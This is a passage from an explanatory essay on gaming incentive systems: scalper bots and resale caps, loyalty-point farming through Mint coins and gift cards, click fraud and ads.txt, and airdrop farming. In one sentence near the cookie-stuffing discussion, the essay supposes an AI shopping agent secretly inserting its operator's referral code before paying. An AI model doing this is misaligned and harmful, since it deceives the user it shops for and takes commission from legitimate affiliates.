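Sneaker shops have moved many limited releases from first come, first served to a draw. Customers enter their details during a set period, and the shop charges the winners. But the shoes aren't tied to the winner's name and can be resold to anybody, so bot developers responded with tools that enter the draw under many accounts. A shop can limit entries to one per card or address, which makes each extra entry more expensive. It can also require winners to collect the shoes in person with identification, though that is hard on customers who live far away.

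China's railways took the opposite approach, tying tickets to named passengers but still selling them first come, first served. Since 2012, passengers on all trains have had to buy tickets under their own names and identity numbers, so touts can no longer buy a stack of tickets before the Lunar New Year rush and sell them outside the station. But because speed still mattered, travel apps began charging passengers for repeatedly trying to buy tickets on their behalf. In 2019 the railways expanded an official waiting list for returned tickets, which gives passengers less reason to pay an app.

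A problem with waiting lists is that people join before they need anything. Hakimov and colleagues mention Stockholm's list for rental apartments, where the wait had reached 20 years and parents were signing up newborn babies.

Some performers have tied concert tickets to the original buyer. Tickets for Miley Cyrus's 2007–08 tour cost at most $64 and sold out in about twelve minutes, and some then appeared online for more than $2,000. For her next tour, in 2009, buyers had to show the credit card they had paid with at the door. Bruce Springsteen, Metallica and U2 have also experimented with tickets that buyers can't transfer. *Hamilton* combined a resale ban with a lottery, selling 46 seats a night to winners for $10 each.

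Non-transferable tickets let a performer charge less than the market price without brokers capturing the difference, but they are inconvenient for anyone who falls ill or wants to give a ticket away. At the 2012 London Olympics, corporate sponsors left large blocks of seats empty when they found at the last minute that they couldn't attend. A seller can avoid this by taking tickets back and offering them to the next person in line. If refunds are free and easy, though, people will buy tickets they may not use, so Bhave and Budish point to the airlines' mix of refunds and cancellation fees as a model. Resale companies have opposed restrictions on transfer, and eBay and StubHub helped fund the Fan Freedom Project, which lobbies against them.

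### Capping the resale price

A price cap is a milder restriction, since fans can still sell a ticket to anyone as long as they don't profit. On December 1, 2026, the UK government promised to introduce a price cap bill within weeks (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law*, 2026). The bill would limit the resale price to the original price plus unavoidable fees, cap what resale platforms charge, and bar people from reselling more tickets than they were entitled to buy. Platforms, including social media companies, would have to enforce the rules or face fines of up to 10 percent of global turnover.

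Parliament has not yet passed any of this. A ban could take effect by mid-2027, according to *UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Scalping Ban; Will US Follow?* (Houghton, 2026). The resale company Viagogo complains that the government is acting without a broader inquiry into the dominance of the original ticket sellers. The government expects the cap to save fans up to £112 million a year and lower the average resale price by £37, according to City AM's *Ticket tout bill branded as ‘not enough’ as Labour confirms crackdown*.

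An effective cap would badly hurt a business like Elite Events, the Georgia broker. Even under the looser cap that Vermont adopted in 2026, 10 percent above face value, it could have added only $5 to $7.50 to the price of each Tate McRae ticket, little or nothing more than it paid its hired buyers.

In *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Shearer (2026) makes the fullest recent argument for caps in the United States. Shearer proposes banning resale above face value and limiting platforms' processing fees to 10 percent. Of the $11 billion, $6.8 billion is excess fees, which a resale cap alone wouldn't reduce. The other $4.5 billion is brokers' markups, calculated as $4.9 billion from sales above face value minus the $414 million that buyers save when brokers sell at a loss.

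Many economists object that a cap stops tickets from reaching the people who want them most. If resale is capped at face value, a mildly interested fan who would sell a $100 seat for $300 might keep it, and somebody willing to pay $300 would miss out. Shearer replies that the person who pays most may only be the richest. Shearer also rejects the usual defense of high prices, that they encourage suppliers to produce more, because here the money goes to brokers instead of performers and venues. Both disputes are partly about values, but Leslie and Sorensen found that resale had only a small net benefit, which suggests that a cap wouldn't lose much even by the economists' own measure.

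The other objection is that buyers and sellers will move to places where nobody enforces the cap and fraud is more common, such as Facebook groups. Shearer thinks this fear is overblown because digital tickets are harder to counterfeit, banks refund defrauded customers and ticket fraud is a fairly small problem. The UK's bill also covers social media. A buyer and seller could still evade the cap by transferring a ticket at face value through an official app and settling the rest in cash, though a broker would find it hard to sell thousands of tickets that way.

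Evidence from older American laws gives economists some support. A 2005 study of National Football League tickets, which Leslie and Sorensen summarize in their draft, found that where resale laws were stricter, fewer tickets were resold and resale prices were higher. One would expect this if a law drives out some sellers and the rest ignore it. But governments rarely enforced those laws. Shearer's proposal would make platforms liable as well as brokers, and a regulator can watch a few large websites much more easily than thousands of sellers.

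Shearer counts more than a dozen places that already ban resale above face value, including Ireland, France, Italy and Japan. The number of bans is little evidence of how well they work. A convincing test would compare prices and fraud before and after a cap, both in private sales and on the platforms that have to obey it. Researchers could run this test on Vermont's new law and a similar one that the District of Columbia's council passed in July 2026, using neighboring states for comparison.

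## How were loyalty points farmed, and which rule changes ended it?

A company that issues loyalty points decides what they will buy, and it can change that even after customers have earned them. Ticket sellers have no such power over a seat they have already sold. But loyalty programs were slow to use this power against farming, partly because most farming was legal and much of it looked like good business.

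### A private currency

American Airlines launched what many consider the first airline loyalty program in 1981. By 2005, travelers worldwide had accumulated 14 trillion unredeemed points, according to Orhun, Guo and Hagemann in *Reaching for Gold*. Airlines also sell miles to banks, which give them to cardholders for each dollar charged. Banks can usually afford the miles because shops pay a fee on every card purchase and some cardholders pay interest. Crypto projects have since copied the format, issuing points that may later turn into tokens.

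Some programs fix the exchange rate, for instance at 100 points to the dollar. In others it varies, so 25,000 points might buy either a cheap flight or an expensive one. The American Marketing Association's *When Do Consumers Decide to Redeem Rewards Points?* reports that members are less likely to redeem points when the rate varies. Farmers, who study these rates closely, can pick the flights where a point is worth most.

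The US government accidentally gave farmers a way to earn points at almost no cost.

### The Mint's dollar coins

In June 2008 the US Mint began selling dollar coins directly to the public. Congress wanted the coins to circulate, but most Americans preferred paper bills, so the Mint charged only face value, paid for shipping and accepted credit cards. It limited purchases of each presidential coin to $500. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Mint blocks frequent fliers' scheme to collect easy miles*, it set no limit on the Native American dollar.

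A cardholder could order $10,000 in coins from the U.S. Mint, deposit them at a bank and use the deposit to pay the card bill. On a typical airline card, this earned 10,000 miles and required only a trip to the bank. The Mint paid the card fees and shipping, the card issuer paid for the miles, and local banks had to send the unwanted coins back to the Federal Reserve.

Mint officials noticed the problem that summer. The 20 biggest customers had each bought between $219,000 and $696,000 in coins, according to an NPR report carried by the Ohio station WYSO, and banks were receiving coins still in the Mint's packaging. The largest of those purchases would have weighed more than five tonnes.

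In November 2009 the Mint began writing to about 75 buyers to ask why they needed so many coins. Some had good explanations, such as owning a coin-operated laundromat. The Mint barred about 20 who didn't. It told the Los Angeles Times that fewer than 1 percent of its 40,000 orders were suspicious, but that share understates the problem, since the top 20 customers alone had bought well over $4 million in coins.

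The Mint also limited customers to 1,000 coins every ten days and made them agree to the program's purpose. It said coin purchases would count as cash advances, which usually earn no rewards, but Zielinski writes in *Why impose $12.50 Direct Ship fee?* that this was false.

Orders for Native American dollars fell from 88.7 million in 2009 to 52 million in 2010, but this drop probably overstates the effect of the warnings and limits. Direct shipments of all dollar coins rose by 6.5 percent, to 90.7 million, in the year to September 2010, according to the Mint's annual report, which is included in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the United States Mint's Fiscal Years 2010 and 2009 Financial Statements* (2010). More than a third of those shipments were presidential coins, and some farmers may have switched to them. The year also began a few weeks before the Mint sent its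 letters, so the total includes some orders from before the crackdown.

Customers could still buy $36,500 in coins a year under the limit. Ben Schlappig, a travel blogger who ordered at the limit, told NPR he had bought perhaps $30,000 or $40,000 worth and had just flown first class to Australia and Asia on miles, "partly thanks to the dollar coin program." The limit reduced how much each person could make, but people still had reason to continue because every coin was profitable.

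On July 22, 2011, the Mint stopped accepting cards for Direct Ship coins. CoinNews' *US Mint Eliminates Credit Card Purchases in $1 Coin Direct Ship Program* (2011) quotes its statement that earlier measures had "eliminated a significant amount of misuse" but that some remained. By then the Mint had shipped 284 million coins to 32,150 buyers, according to Numismatic News' *Mint ends credit sales for Direct Ship*, and its software for spotting abusers had not solved the problem.

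Buyers could still pay by check, wire transfer or money order, none of which earns miles. The Mint no longer had to identify farmers, and a laundromat owner could still get coins without explaining anything. The farmers' guide on the FlyerTalk forum, IAHtraveler's *US Mint Dollar Coin FAQ* (2009), gained a notice that the program's usefulness for free miles "has gone away."

Shipment figures don't reliably show how much the card ban achieved, because the official numbers conflict. The Federal Reserve's *2011 Report to the Congress on the Presidential $1 Coin Program* (2011) gives 16 million Native American dollars shipped directly by June 1 of that year. The next year's *Annual Report to the Congress on the Presidential $1 Coin Program* (2012) gives 40 million for all of 2011, which would mean shipments hardly slowed after the ban. The Federal Reserve's *Presidential $1 Coin Program* (2025)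 gives 77 million for 2011 and 1.4 million for 2012, but the Mint closed the direct sales program in early 2012, so that drop can't be attributed to the card ban. The forum notice and the fact that paying by check earns no miles are better evidence of the ban's effect.

In November 2011 the Mint added a charge of $12.50 for each $250 box. That 5 percent fee would have made the scheme unprofitable for anyone earning a mile or two per dollar, even if the Mint had continued to accept cards. Zielinski complained that the Mint introduced the fee after the farmers had left, so only legitimate customers paid it.

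### Gift cards and money orders

Farmers didn't need coins if they could turn a card purchase into a money order, because banks accept money orders as deposits. Shops usually refuse credit cards for money orders, but many accepted prepaid gift cards, which work like debit cards.

The best-documented case of such manufactured spending is in the US Tax Court's opinion in *Konstantin Anikeev and Nadezhda Anikeev v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2021). The Anikeevs, a married couple, had American Express cards that paid 5 percent back at supermarkets and drugstores once they had spent $6,500 in a year, with no limit on the cash back.

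The couple bought as many Visa gift cards as they could at local groceries and pharmacies. They used the gift cards to buy money orders, deposited those, and used the money to pay the American Express bill. A $500 gift card earned about $25, and the fees for the card and the money order came to $6 or $7, so they kept about $18. Their combined credit limit was only $50,500, so they had to pay the bill repeatedly to make room for more purchases.

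The couple charged $1.2 million in 2013 and $5.2 million in 2014. If all the 2014 charges had been for $500 gift cards, they would have bought an average of 28 a day. They redeemed $36,200 in rewards in 2013 and $277,275 in 2014, when they reported $161,480 in wages.

American Express's terms excluded prepaid cards and cash equivalents from rewards, but the company paid rewards on them anyway. An issuer usually sees the shop and the total, not the items bought. The pattern was still hard to miss on Konstantin's card, where more than 99 percent of the charges in 2013 were for gift cards, reloadable debit cards and money orders, nearly all in transactions of more than $400. American Express closed both cards in late 2014 but paid out the remaining rewards.

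The Internal Revenue Service then tried to tax about $312,000 of the rewards as income. It had long treated card rewards as a discount on the purchase, which isn't income, but it argued that the Anikeevs had really bought cash, which can't be discounted. Goeke disagreed about the gift cards, which made up most of the purchases. A gift card is a product that people pay a fee for, so the 5 percent was a nontaxable discount. But the rewards were taxable when the couple used their American Express cards to buy money orders directly or to load money onto debit cards, because they received only money in return.

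Judge Goeke suggested that the couple might have made a taxable gain when they converted discounted gift cards into money orders, but the IRS had dropped that argument. He urged the IRS to write clearer rules instead of relying on individual lawsuits. The decision left most of this couple's profit untaxed, but it did not settle whether the IRS could win a similar case with a better argument.

Both the coin and gift card schemes depended on manual labor. The farmers filled in order forms, stood at tills and carried boxes because the reward was large enough to pay for their time. Automation would have reduced the work of ordering, but the errands limited how much one person could do, a limit that doesn't exist when every step happens online. An AI agent could compare card offers, track deadlines and place orders, but someone would still have to take the coins to the bank.

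### Paying for dollars instead of miles

Airlines had a similar problem because they awarded miles by distance flown. Some travelers made "mileage runs," long trips on cheap tickets taken only for the miles. A $300 ticket for a 5,000-mile trip earned as many miles as a $1,200 ticket for the same trip. Starting in 2014, big US airlines required minimum spending for elite status, and they later based the miles themselves on the fare. At five miles per dollar, the rate Delta introduced for its ordinary members in 2015, the cheaper ticket earns 1,500 miles and the more expensive one earns 6,000.

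Starbucks made the same change in 2016. It had given one star per transaction, so some customers asked staff to ring up each item separately. Many members resented the new rule, but membership rose 18 percent over the following year, according to the Smith School of Business' *Who's Afraid of the Strategic Consumer*.

*Strategic Consumers, Revenue Management, and the Design of Loyalty Programs*, by Chun and Ovchinnikov, models such a switch for customers who plan ahead to earn elite status. It finds that a firm can profit from these customers under either kind of rule if it sets its prices and status requirements together. Rewarding spending lets the firm profit more and in a wider range of conditions, without leaving customers worse off.

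Suppose a traveler needs one more trip to reach elite status and can pay $300 now or wait for a $200 sale. If the airline counts trips, both tickets count equally toward status, so the traveler waits. If it counts dollars, the traveler may pay $300 to reach the threshold. Both sides can gain if the airline returns some of the extra revenue through lower ordinary prices. *Why Loyalty Programs Based on Consumer Spending Can Be a Win Win*, in strategy+business, points out that this price cut is essential. Without it, the airline just gets more money from people who want status.

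Awarding points by dollars spent deters mileage runs because the airline keeps the fare. It doesn't deter manufactured spending, because banks already awarded points that way and the Anikeevs got their money back. Spending is a good measure of a customer's value only if the company giving the rewards keeps a reasonable share of the money.

Ordinary members also change their behavior to earn rewards. Orhun and colleagues studied 3.5 million members of a large US airline's program in 2010 and 2011, when status required 25,000 miles in a calendar year. Members roughly on pace for status paid 8 percent more on average than other passengers on the same flight. They also became more willing to choose the airline on routes where competitors had more to offer. Both effects were weaker among members far behind or well ahead of that pace, as one would expect if status was the reason.

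The price effect was larger on business trips, which the researchers identified as trips without a Saturday night away. They estimate that companies would save at least 7 percent of their travel costs if employees paid for their own tickets. These travelers took real trips and broke no rules, but they spent their employers' money to benefit themselves. The switch to rewarding spending may make this worse, because a more expensive ticket then earns more credit toward status. The airline and the traveler could both gain at the employer's expense.

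### Bonuses, clawbacks and devaluation

Card issuers often give their largest rewards to new customers, such as points worth several hundred dollars for spending a few thousand dollars in the first three months. Farmers collected the bonus, cancelled the card and applied again. In 2014 American Express began limiting welcome bonuses to one per lifetime for each type of card. Chase later became known for rejecting people who had opened five or more cards in two years.

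These limits are harder to evade than ticket limits. A bank has to verify an applicant's legal identity, and it can see the person's credit history, including cards from other banks. A farmer who wants a second bonus has to find a willing relative or commit identity fraud.

Issuers also have more time than ticket sellers to catch abuse. The Anikeevs couldn't redeem their rewards until after the next billing period, and then only if the card was in good standing. Card terms commonly let an issuer cancel points if it suspects abuse. This can hurt a farmer more than a refusal at the outset, because the farmer has already paid the fees. But it also lets the issuer judge a dispute in which its own money is at stake. An honest customer can easily look like a farmer, as the Mint's laundromat owners show.

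Account theft is a different problem from farming. Thieves break into members' accounts and spend points the members earned honestly, so changing the rules for earning points won't stop them, though better login security might.

Loyalty programs can respond to farming by making every point worth less, but honest members lose too. The Anikeevs' costs suggest how much. Their fees came to about 1.3 percent of what they charged to their cards, so to make their method unprofitable, American Express would have had to cut its 5 percent reward by roughly three-quarters for everyone, including families buying groceries. Orhun and colleagues note that airlines periodically raise the number of miles needed for a free ticket, although farming is only one possible reason.

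Devaluation may hurt honest members more than farmers, because a farmer who expects it can spend points as soon as they arrive, while many ordinary members save theirs. *Modeling User Redemption Behavior in Complex Incentive Digital Environment* (2025), which examined how people used points from a government grant, suggests that some people treat points as a store of value even though the points earn no interest.

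Companies can avoid cutting rewards for everyone by tailoring them to each customer, but this also has critics. *On The Limited Cost of Consistency In Points-Based Rewards Programs* (2025) cites reports of a "loyalty penalty," in which companies use data from their apps to offer worse terms to customers who were likely to buy anyway.

A cap targets farmers much better. American Express's Blue Cash Preferred card, for example, has paid 6 percent back on only the first $6,000 spent at US supermarkets each year. That is about what an average American household spends on groceries, so most families lose little or nothing. A gift card farmer can earn at most $360 a year at that rate, before fees.

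## Why does click fraud persist when advertisers know about it?

An advertiser that pays for clicks knows only that something clicked, whereas a card issuer can usually tell that a purchase took place. Advertisers have known for two decades that software often does the clicking. They keep buying ads partly because they can bid less for every click to make up for the fake ones. Lower bids can spare both advertisers and the companies selling the ads much of the cost of fraud, which helps explain why it persists.

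### Views, clicks and sales

Advertisers pay in three main ways. Some pay per view, at a price usually quoted per thousand views. Search advertisers mostly pay per click. Others pay only when someone buys something or takes another valuable action, such as leaving contact details or installing an app.

Paying per view, per click or per sale can cost an advertiser the same if the audience is genuine. If one viewer in 100 clicks and one clicker in 20 buys, then $10 per thousand views, $1 per click and $20 per sale all cost $10 per thousand views. The costs differ when the audience is fake, because software can produce a million views or clicks very cheaply, while a sale requires somebody to pay.

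People fake clicks for two main reasons. Platforms such as Google place ads on other people's websites and share the revenue, so a site's owner can make money by clicking the ads. A competitor may also click a rival's ads to use up its budget. When the budget runs out, the rival's ad disappears and the next bidder moves up without paying more per click. Wilbur and Zhu point out in *Click Fraud*, a 2009 economic analysis, that making a rival poorer is not in itself much reward for the effort. In research they cite, clicks on ads for "mesothelioma attorney," a search by people with an asbestos-related cancer, cost an average of $35, so 29 clicks would exhaust a $1,000 budget.

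### How bids absorb fraud

In Wilbur and Zhu's basic model, two advertisers compete for one ad slot. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid for each click. Suppose the ad gets 800 genuine clicks a month, each worth $1 to the lower bidder. Without fraud, the platform earns $800.

Now suppose there are also 200 fake clicks, and everybody knows it. Since 20 percent of clicks are worthless, the lower bidder offers $0.80 per click. The winner pays that price for 1,000 clicks, which again comes to $800, or $1 for each genuine click, so neither the winner nor the platform loses anything.

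In 2006 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, described this adjustment as "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen." Google soon published a blog post titled "Let Click Fraud Happen? Um, No."

Honest websites lose money because they now receive a share of $0.80 for each genuine click instead of a share of $1, and the difference goes to sites that cheat. A site's fake clicks also lower the price it receives, but hardly at all when the ad appears on thousands of sites. Wilbur and Zhu suggest letting advertisers bid separately for each site, so that a site's fake clicks would mainly lower its own price.

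### When a platform gains from fraud

In practice advertisers don't know how much fraud to expect. Suppose an ad gets 800 real clicks every month, and in one month out of four it also gets 800 fake ones. Over time 20 percent of clicks are still fake, but advertisers have to bid without knowing which kind of month it will be. They can limit their losses by setting a monthly budget that covers only 800 clicks.

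These invented numbers give the following results in Wilbur and Zhu's model:

| | Price per click | Average clicks paid for | Platform's average monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advertisers know each month's fraud** | $1, or $0.50 in the bad month | 1,000 | $800 |
| **Fraud is uncertain, advertisers are alike** | $0.75 | 800 | $600 |
| **Fraud is uncertain, one advertiser values clicks far more** | $0.875 | 1,000 | $875 |

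If the advertisers are alike, both set the limited budget. In the bad month the winner runs out of money halfway through, and in the model the loser then gets the slot for free. On average, the winner therefore gets 700 genuine clicks a month and the loser gets 100. Winning is worth only $600 more than losing, or $0.75 for each of the 800 clicks the winner pays for, and the platform loses $200.

Suppose a genuine click is worth $3 to one advertiser and $1 to the other. Even in the bad month, when half the clicks are fake, the average click is worth $1.50 to the stronger advertiser, so it doesn't limit its budget. The weaker one assumes it could stop at 800 clicks, of which 700 would be genuine on average, so it bids $0.875 per click. The stronger advertiser pays that price for every click, including all 1,600 in the bad month, and the platform makes $75 more on average than it would without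 fraud.

Wilbur and Zhu expect fraud to hurt platforms in auctions for generic search terms, where similar companies compete, and to help platforms when one company gains much more than its rivals, as with searches for its own brand. Their model has only one platform and one ad slot, so it predicts the direction of these effects better than their size.

The result also changes when fraud rates differ between advertisers. If 20 percent of the winner's clicks are fake but the runner-up would have none, the runner-up still bids $1 per click, and the winner pays $1,000 for 800 genuine clicks. If only the runner-up would suffer fraud, it bids $0.80 per click, and the platform's revenue from the winner's 800 clicks falls to $640.

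The opposing argument is that platforms make more money by policing fraud. Advertisers who distrust a platform may spend less, and the platform has to share revenue from fake clicks with the websites that produced them. In 2005 George Reyes, then Google's chief financial officer, warned that click fraud could threaten the company's business model. Google paid $90 million in 2006 to settle a lawsuit over click fraud.

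These incentives are real, and Wilbur and Zhu's model supports them in competitive auctions. But advertisers can't easily tell how hard a platform is trying, because a platform that explained its filters would teach fraudsters to evade them. Competition may not help much either, since an advertiser that profits from each click will probably buy from every large platform. Like ticket sellers that earn fees on brokers' resales, a platform can fight the attacks that hurt it and be less thorough about the rest. Wilbur and Zhu therefore recommend a neutral auditor.

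### Methbot and 3ve

The best-documented frauds faked both the visitors and the websites. From 2014 to 2016, a Russian named Aleksandr Zhukov ran an advertising network that claimed to show video ads on well-known sites. According to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, 2021), he rented more than 2,000 servers and programmed them to load the ads on blank pages. The servers falsely reported that the pages belonged to more than 6,000 publishers, including The New York Times.

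The scheme's software, known as Methbot, also imitated people by moving a fake mouse, stopping videos midway, getting past CAPTCHAs and appearing to be signed in to Facebook. Zhukov leased more than 765,000 internet addresses and registered them under the names of large internet providers, so that the servers looked like home computers. Advertisers and other companies lost more than $7 million, of which Zhukov kept over $4.8 million. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 10 years.

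Sergey Ovsyannikov, a Kazakh programmer who helped Methbot evade fraud detection, also led a larger scheme called 3ve. 3ve used malware to control other people's computers, which had real home internet addresses. The prosecutors' *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* (2022) reports that more than 1.7 million infected computers opened hidden browsers and loaded pages imitating more than 86,000 domains. Businesses paid over $29 million for these ad views, or about $17 per infected computer.

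Ovsyannikov and a colleague, Yevgeniy Timchenko, pleaded guilty in 2019. A third man, Aleksandr Isaev, was still at large in 2022, when the government announced that it had recovered $15.1 million, more than half of what businesses had paid.

These penalties were far heavier than those for ticket brokers, and the shutdown was effective. Bjorke (2018), in *Industry collaboration leads to takedown of the “3ve” ad fraud operation*, reports that Google saw 3ve's traffic fall close to zero within 18 hours. But Google had identified the operation in 2017, and 3ve kept running while the FBI built its case. A text file had already done much to contain the operation before the arrests.

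### A public list of sellers

Methbot and 3ve both exploited the fact that an advertiser buying through an automated auction had no reliable way to check where its ad would appear. A seller could falsely claim to offer space on The New York Times' website, for example.

In 2017 the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, introduced ads.txt. A publisher puts a file with that name on its website, listing every company allowed to sell its ad space. When somebody offers space on the site, the buyer's software checks the file and can refuse the offer if the seller isn't listed. A fraudster who imitates the publisher's pages still can't edit the file without access to the real site.

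AdExchanger's *How Ads.txt Took Down 3ve, As The FBI Took Down Its Creators* cites an analysis in which Google and the security firm White Ops found that ads.txt could have stopped 80 percent of 3ve's offers in early 2018. As more publishers adopted ads.txt, 3ve had to imitate smaller, less recognizable sites. Some fraud may also have moved to mobile apps, where ads.txt didn't yet work.

Ads.txt works against this kind of impersonation because the buyer checks whether the seller is on the publisher's list and doesn't have to judge whether a visitor is human. A seller who isn't on the list gains nothing by imitating mouse movements better. The file was also cheap, and more than 620,000 domains had one by November 2018. But ads.txt can't stop a site from sending bots to its own pages, and it depends on publishers carefully choosing which sellers to list.

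Many advertisers didn't know about it. A scheme called 404bot served 1.5 billion video ads over two years and cost advertisers $15 million, AdExchanger reports, citing Integral Ad Science, a company that sells fraud detection. The seller was listed in the publishers' ads.txt files, which name the companies authorized to sell their ad space. It sold some real ad space, but it also sold space on nonexistent pages that it attributed to the same publishers, and it showed those ads to bots. The few hundred domains involved all had enormous ads.txt files.

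Publishers have a reason to let these seller lists grow because each new seller may bring in more buyers, and advertisers bear most of the cost if a seller is dishonest. Integral Ad Science advised publishers to audit their lists and advised buyers to check for addresses of pages that don't exist.

### Why nobody knows the total

White Ops estimated in 2016 that Methbot was taking in $3 million to $5 million a day. At that rate, it would have taken less than three days to make the roughly $7 million that prosecutors established for the whole scheme, which lasted more than two years.

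The two figures measure different things. White Ops multiplied the number of fake views Methbot could supply by an average price of about $13 per thousand (Krebs on Security, 2016). Buyers may not have bought all of those views or paid that price. The arithmetic is also loose, since MarTech's *White Ops reports biggest ad fraud botnet found yet* gives 200 million to 300 million views a day, which would bring in at most $3.9 million a day at that price. The prosecutors' figure may be too low, because they had to prove the payments. The true amount could be well above $7 million and still far below what White Ops' daily rate implies.

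Every estimate of fraud across the industry has the same problem: successful fraud looks like ordinary traffic, so nobody observes the true rate. As with scalper bots, most published figures come from companies that sell protection, and they depend on what each company's software counts as suspicious. Wilbur and Zhu also note that advertisers can often get refunds for detectable fraud, so the fraud in a researcher's dataset may not be what advertisers finally paid for.

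Lunio's *How AI Max can affect invalid traffic rates* (2026) analyzed 114.5 million search clicks and found more invalid traffic among advertisers using AI Max, a Google feature that automates more of a search campaign. Lunio sells protection against such traffic, and the correlation doesn't show that AI Max caused the difference. HUMAN Security, formerly White Ops, warns that a single headline percentage can mislead because rates vary widely by advertiser and channel.

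Mike Ryan used Google's own measure of invalid clicks to examine more than 550 million clicks on online shops' ads from late 2025. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Network Invalid Clicks Report* (2026), ads on Google's Display Network had the highest share of invalid clicks, but its search partners (outside sites that show its search ads) had the most that looked fraudulent rather than accidental. Google's measure doesn't rely on a detection vendor, but it counts only the invalid clicks that Google catches.

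Like counts of blocked bots, the figures in Google's new reporting tool can rise simply because there is more fraud. On November 12, 2026, the company began showing advertisers how much money its filters had saved them and how much it had credited back for fake activity it found after billing. Sharma (2026) also says in *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* that Google reduced advertisers' exposure to invalid leads by an average of 30 percent in 2026. The tool's figures come from Google itself, as Dobler (2026) points out in *Google Ads macht ungültigen Traffic in einer Karte sichtbar*.

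Google also doesn't correct past campaign data when it refunds old clicks, so an advertiser may keep spending on sites that only appeared to perform well.

An advertiser can sometimes get better evidence from its own customers. Nick Abe, who runs a small puzzle app, spent $220 on Google ads for 56 installs. In *I spent $220 on Google app ads*, Abe (2026) found that 33 of those users opened the app once and never returned. On one day, 20 of 21 new devices ran a version that the app store no longer offered. Only 13 installs came from people in the countries Abe was targeting, so each of those cost about $17 instead of the $4 implied by the bill. This was one tiny campaign, but Abe could check what the devices did after Google had counted the installs.

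### Is a shopping agent a fake visitor?

Google defines invalid traffic as activity that "doesn’t come from a real person with genuine interest." When a customer who wants running shoes sends an AI agent to look for them, the interest is genuine, but the agent isn't a person. Under a strict reading, the agent's click is invalid even if the customer then buys the shoes.

The Media Rating Council, the US body that accredits advertising measurement, has not settled the question. Its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists exposure to "human-involved" agents among the "grey-areas" that its new standards effort should address. The council plans to publish a first draft for comment in early 2027 and a second set by the middle of the year, according to *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026). Both will cover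 AI in measurement generally, including invalid traffic.

Some in the industry already want to abandon the rule that only humans count. In *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human*, Zagorski argues for separating fraud from trusted agents that act for real people. Zagorski runs DoubleVerify, which could sell a service that tells them apart. There is a little evidence of demand for such visitors. In PPC Land's *Half of web requests are bots*, a founder says customers sent by AI assistants buy several times as often as the site's average visitor. But those customers may be people following an assistant's recommendation rather than agents doing the clicking.

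Whether an agent's view or click counts as valid should probably depend on what the advertiser is paying for. A video meant to make people feel good about a brand is wasted on software, so an agent's view of it shouldn't count. A click is harder to classify. Suppose a person clicks three ads before buying something, and an agent clicks 30 to compare prices before making the same purchase. Every click comes from a real customer's shopping, but each of the agent's clicks is worth only a tenth as much to advertisers.

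Advertisers could handle clicks from AI agents if they could identify them. Wilbur and Zhu proposed letting advertisers bid one price for clicks from identified accounts and another for anonymous clicks, and a separate price for agents' clicks would work the same way. Without a separate price, advertisers would have to lower their bids for all clicks and would be less sure what they were buying. Agents would also need a way to prove whom they represent, because otherwise a fraudster could label its bots as shopping agents.

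### Paying only for results

Paying per sale avoids much of this problem, since a bot that clicks a thousand times and buys nothing earns nothing. Not all advertisers have switched, partly because platforms have trouble verifying sales, and an advertiser that pays $20 per sale has a reason to hide some. When Google tested payment per action in 2007, it required participants to use its tracking software, but advertisers may not want a company that sets ad prices to know exactly how much they make. Wilbur and Zhu expected payment per action to take some business from payment per click but not replace it.

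Abe's experience also shows that paying for an action helps only if the action is expensive to fake. A bot farm can fake an install or submit a form with an invented name for almost nothing. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads filters miss fake leads*, explains that most screening happens after an ad appears, so bots can reach the forms. A refund for the click doesn't cover the time a salesperson spends calling people who don't exist.

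A purchase is much harder to fake profitably. If the commission is 5 percent, a fraudster has to spend $100 to earn $5, which makes sense only if the card is stolen or the fraudster can return the goods and keep the commission. An advertiser can deal with returns by paying the commission only after the refund period ends.

Even when a sale is genuine, somebody can falsely claim credit for it. Many shops pay commission to affiliates, websites that send them customers, and identify the affiliate by a cookie, a small file in the customer's browser. In cookie stuffing, an affiliate secretly plants this cookie on the computers of people who never clicked its link, and collects a commission if they later buy something. Shawn Hogan and Brian Dunning, two of the biggest earners in eBay's affiliate program, pleaded guilty to wire fraud over such schemes. The customers and purchases were real, so a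 bot filter would not have flagged the sales. An AI agent that shops for people could do something similar by adding its operator's referral code just before it pays.

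## Can a token giveaway separate users from farmers?

An advertiser can wait for a purchase before paying, but a new crypto project may have few paying customers, so it rewards people for having used its service. One person can use the service under a thousand names.

### Why projects give tokens away

Projects use airdrops mainly to attract attention and users. An exchange or a lending service becomes more useful as people put more money into it, so early users are worth paying for. Many tokens also give their holders votes on the project's decisions, and founders often want those votes spread widely. According to *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (Liu and Zhu, 2022), more projects also gave tokens away instead of selling them as regulators became stricter about public token sales.

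To choose the recipients, a project looks up the address, time and amount of past transactions on the blockchain. Hop, a "bridge" that moves tokens from one blockchain to another, required each recipient to have made at least two transfers totaling $1,000 or more. The record shows what an address did but not who controls it. Software can create a new address in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission, so a farmer's main expense is transaction fees. A farmer can also reuse the same money for many addresses. Under Hop's rule, a farmer could send a little over $500 across the bridge and back, then pass it to the next address and repeat.

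### From surprises to points

In September 2020 the exchange Uniswap gave at least 400 tokens, soon worth more than $1,000, to every address that had used it. Few people had expected the giveaway, so most recipients had presumably used Uniswap because they wanted its services.

A surprise airdrop is hard to repeat, because people then start using other services in the hope of a similar gift. Messias, Yaish and Livshits (2023) note in *Airdrops* that farmers prepared for dYdX's airdrop before the exchange announced it. One farmer tried to qualify for tokens from the network ZKsync by setting up a fake exchange and staging a fake airdrop with more than 20,000 accounts. LayerZero, a service that passes messages between blockchains, announced its airdrop in December 2023, months before it decided who qualified, so farmers had time to add to their activity.

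Points schemes make planning even easier, because a farmer can see how many points each action earns, though not always what a point will be worth. The network Blast credited users with points for depositing money and recruiting others, and took in $1.1 billion before it launched. Deposits are at least harder to fake than transfers, since the same dollar can't sit in two accounts at once.

### What recipients did with the tokens

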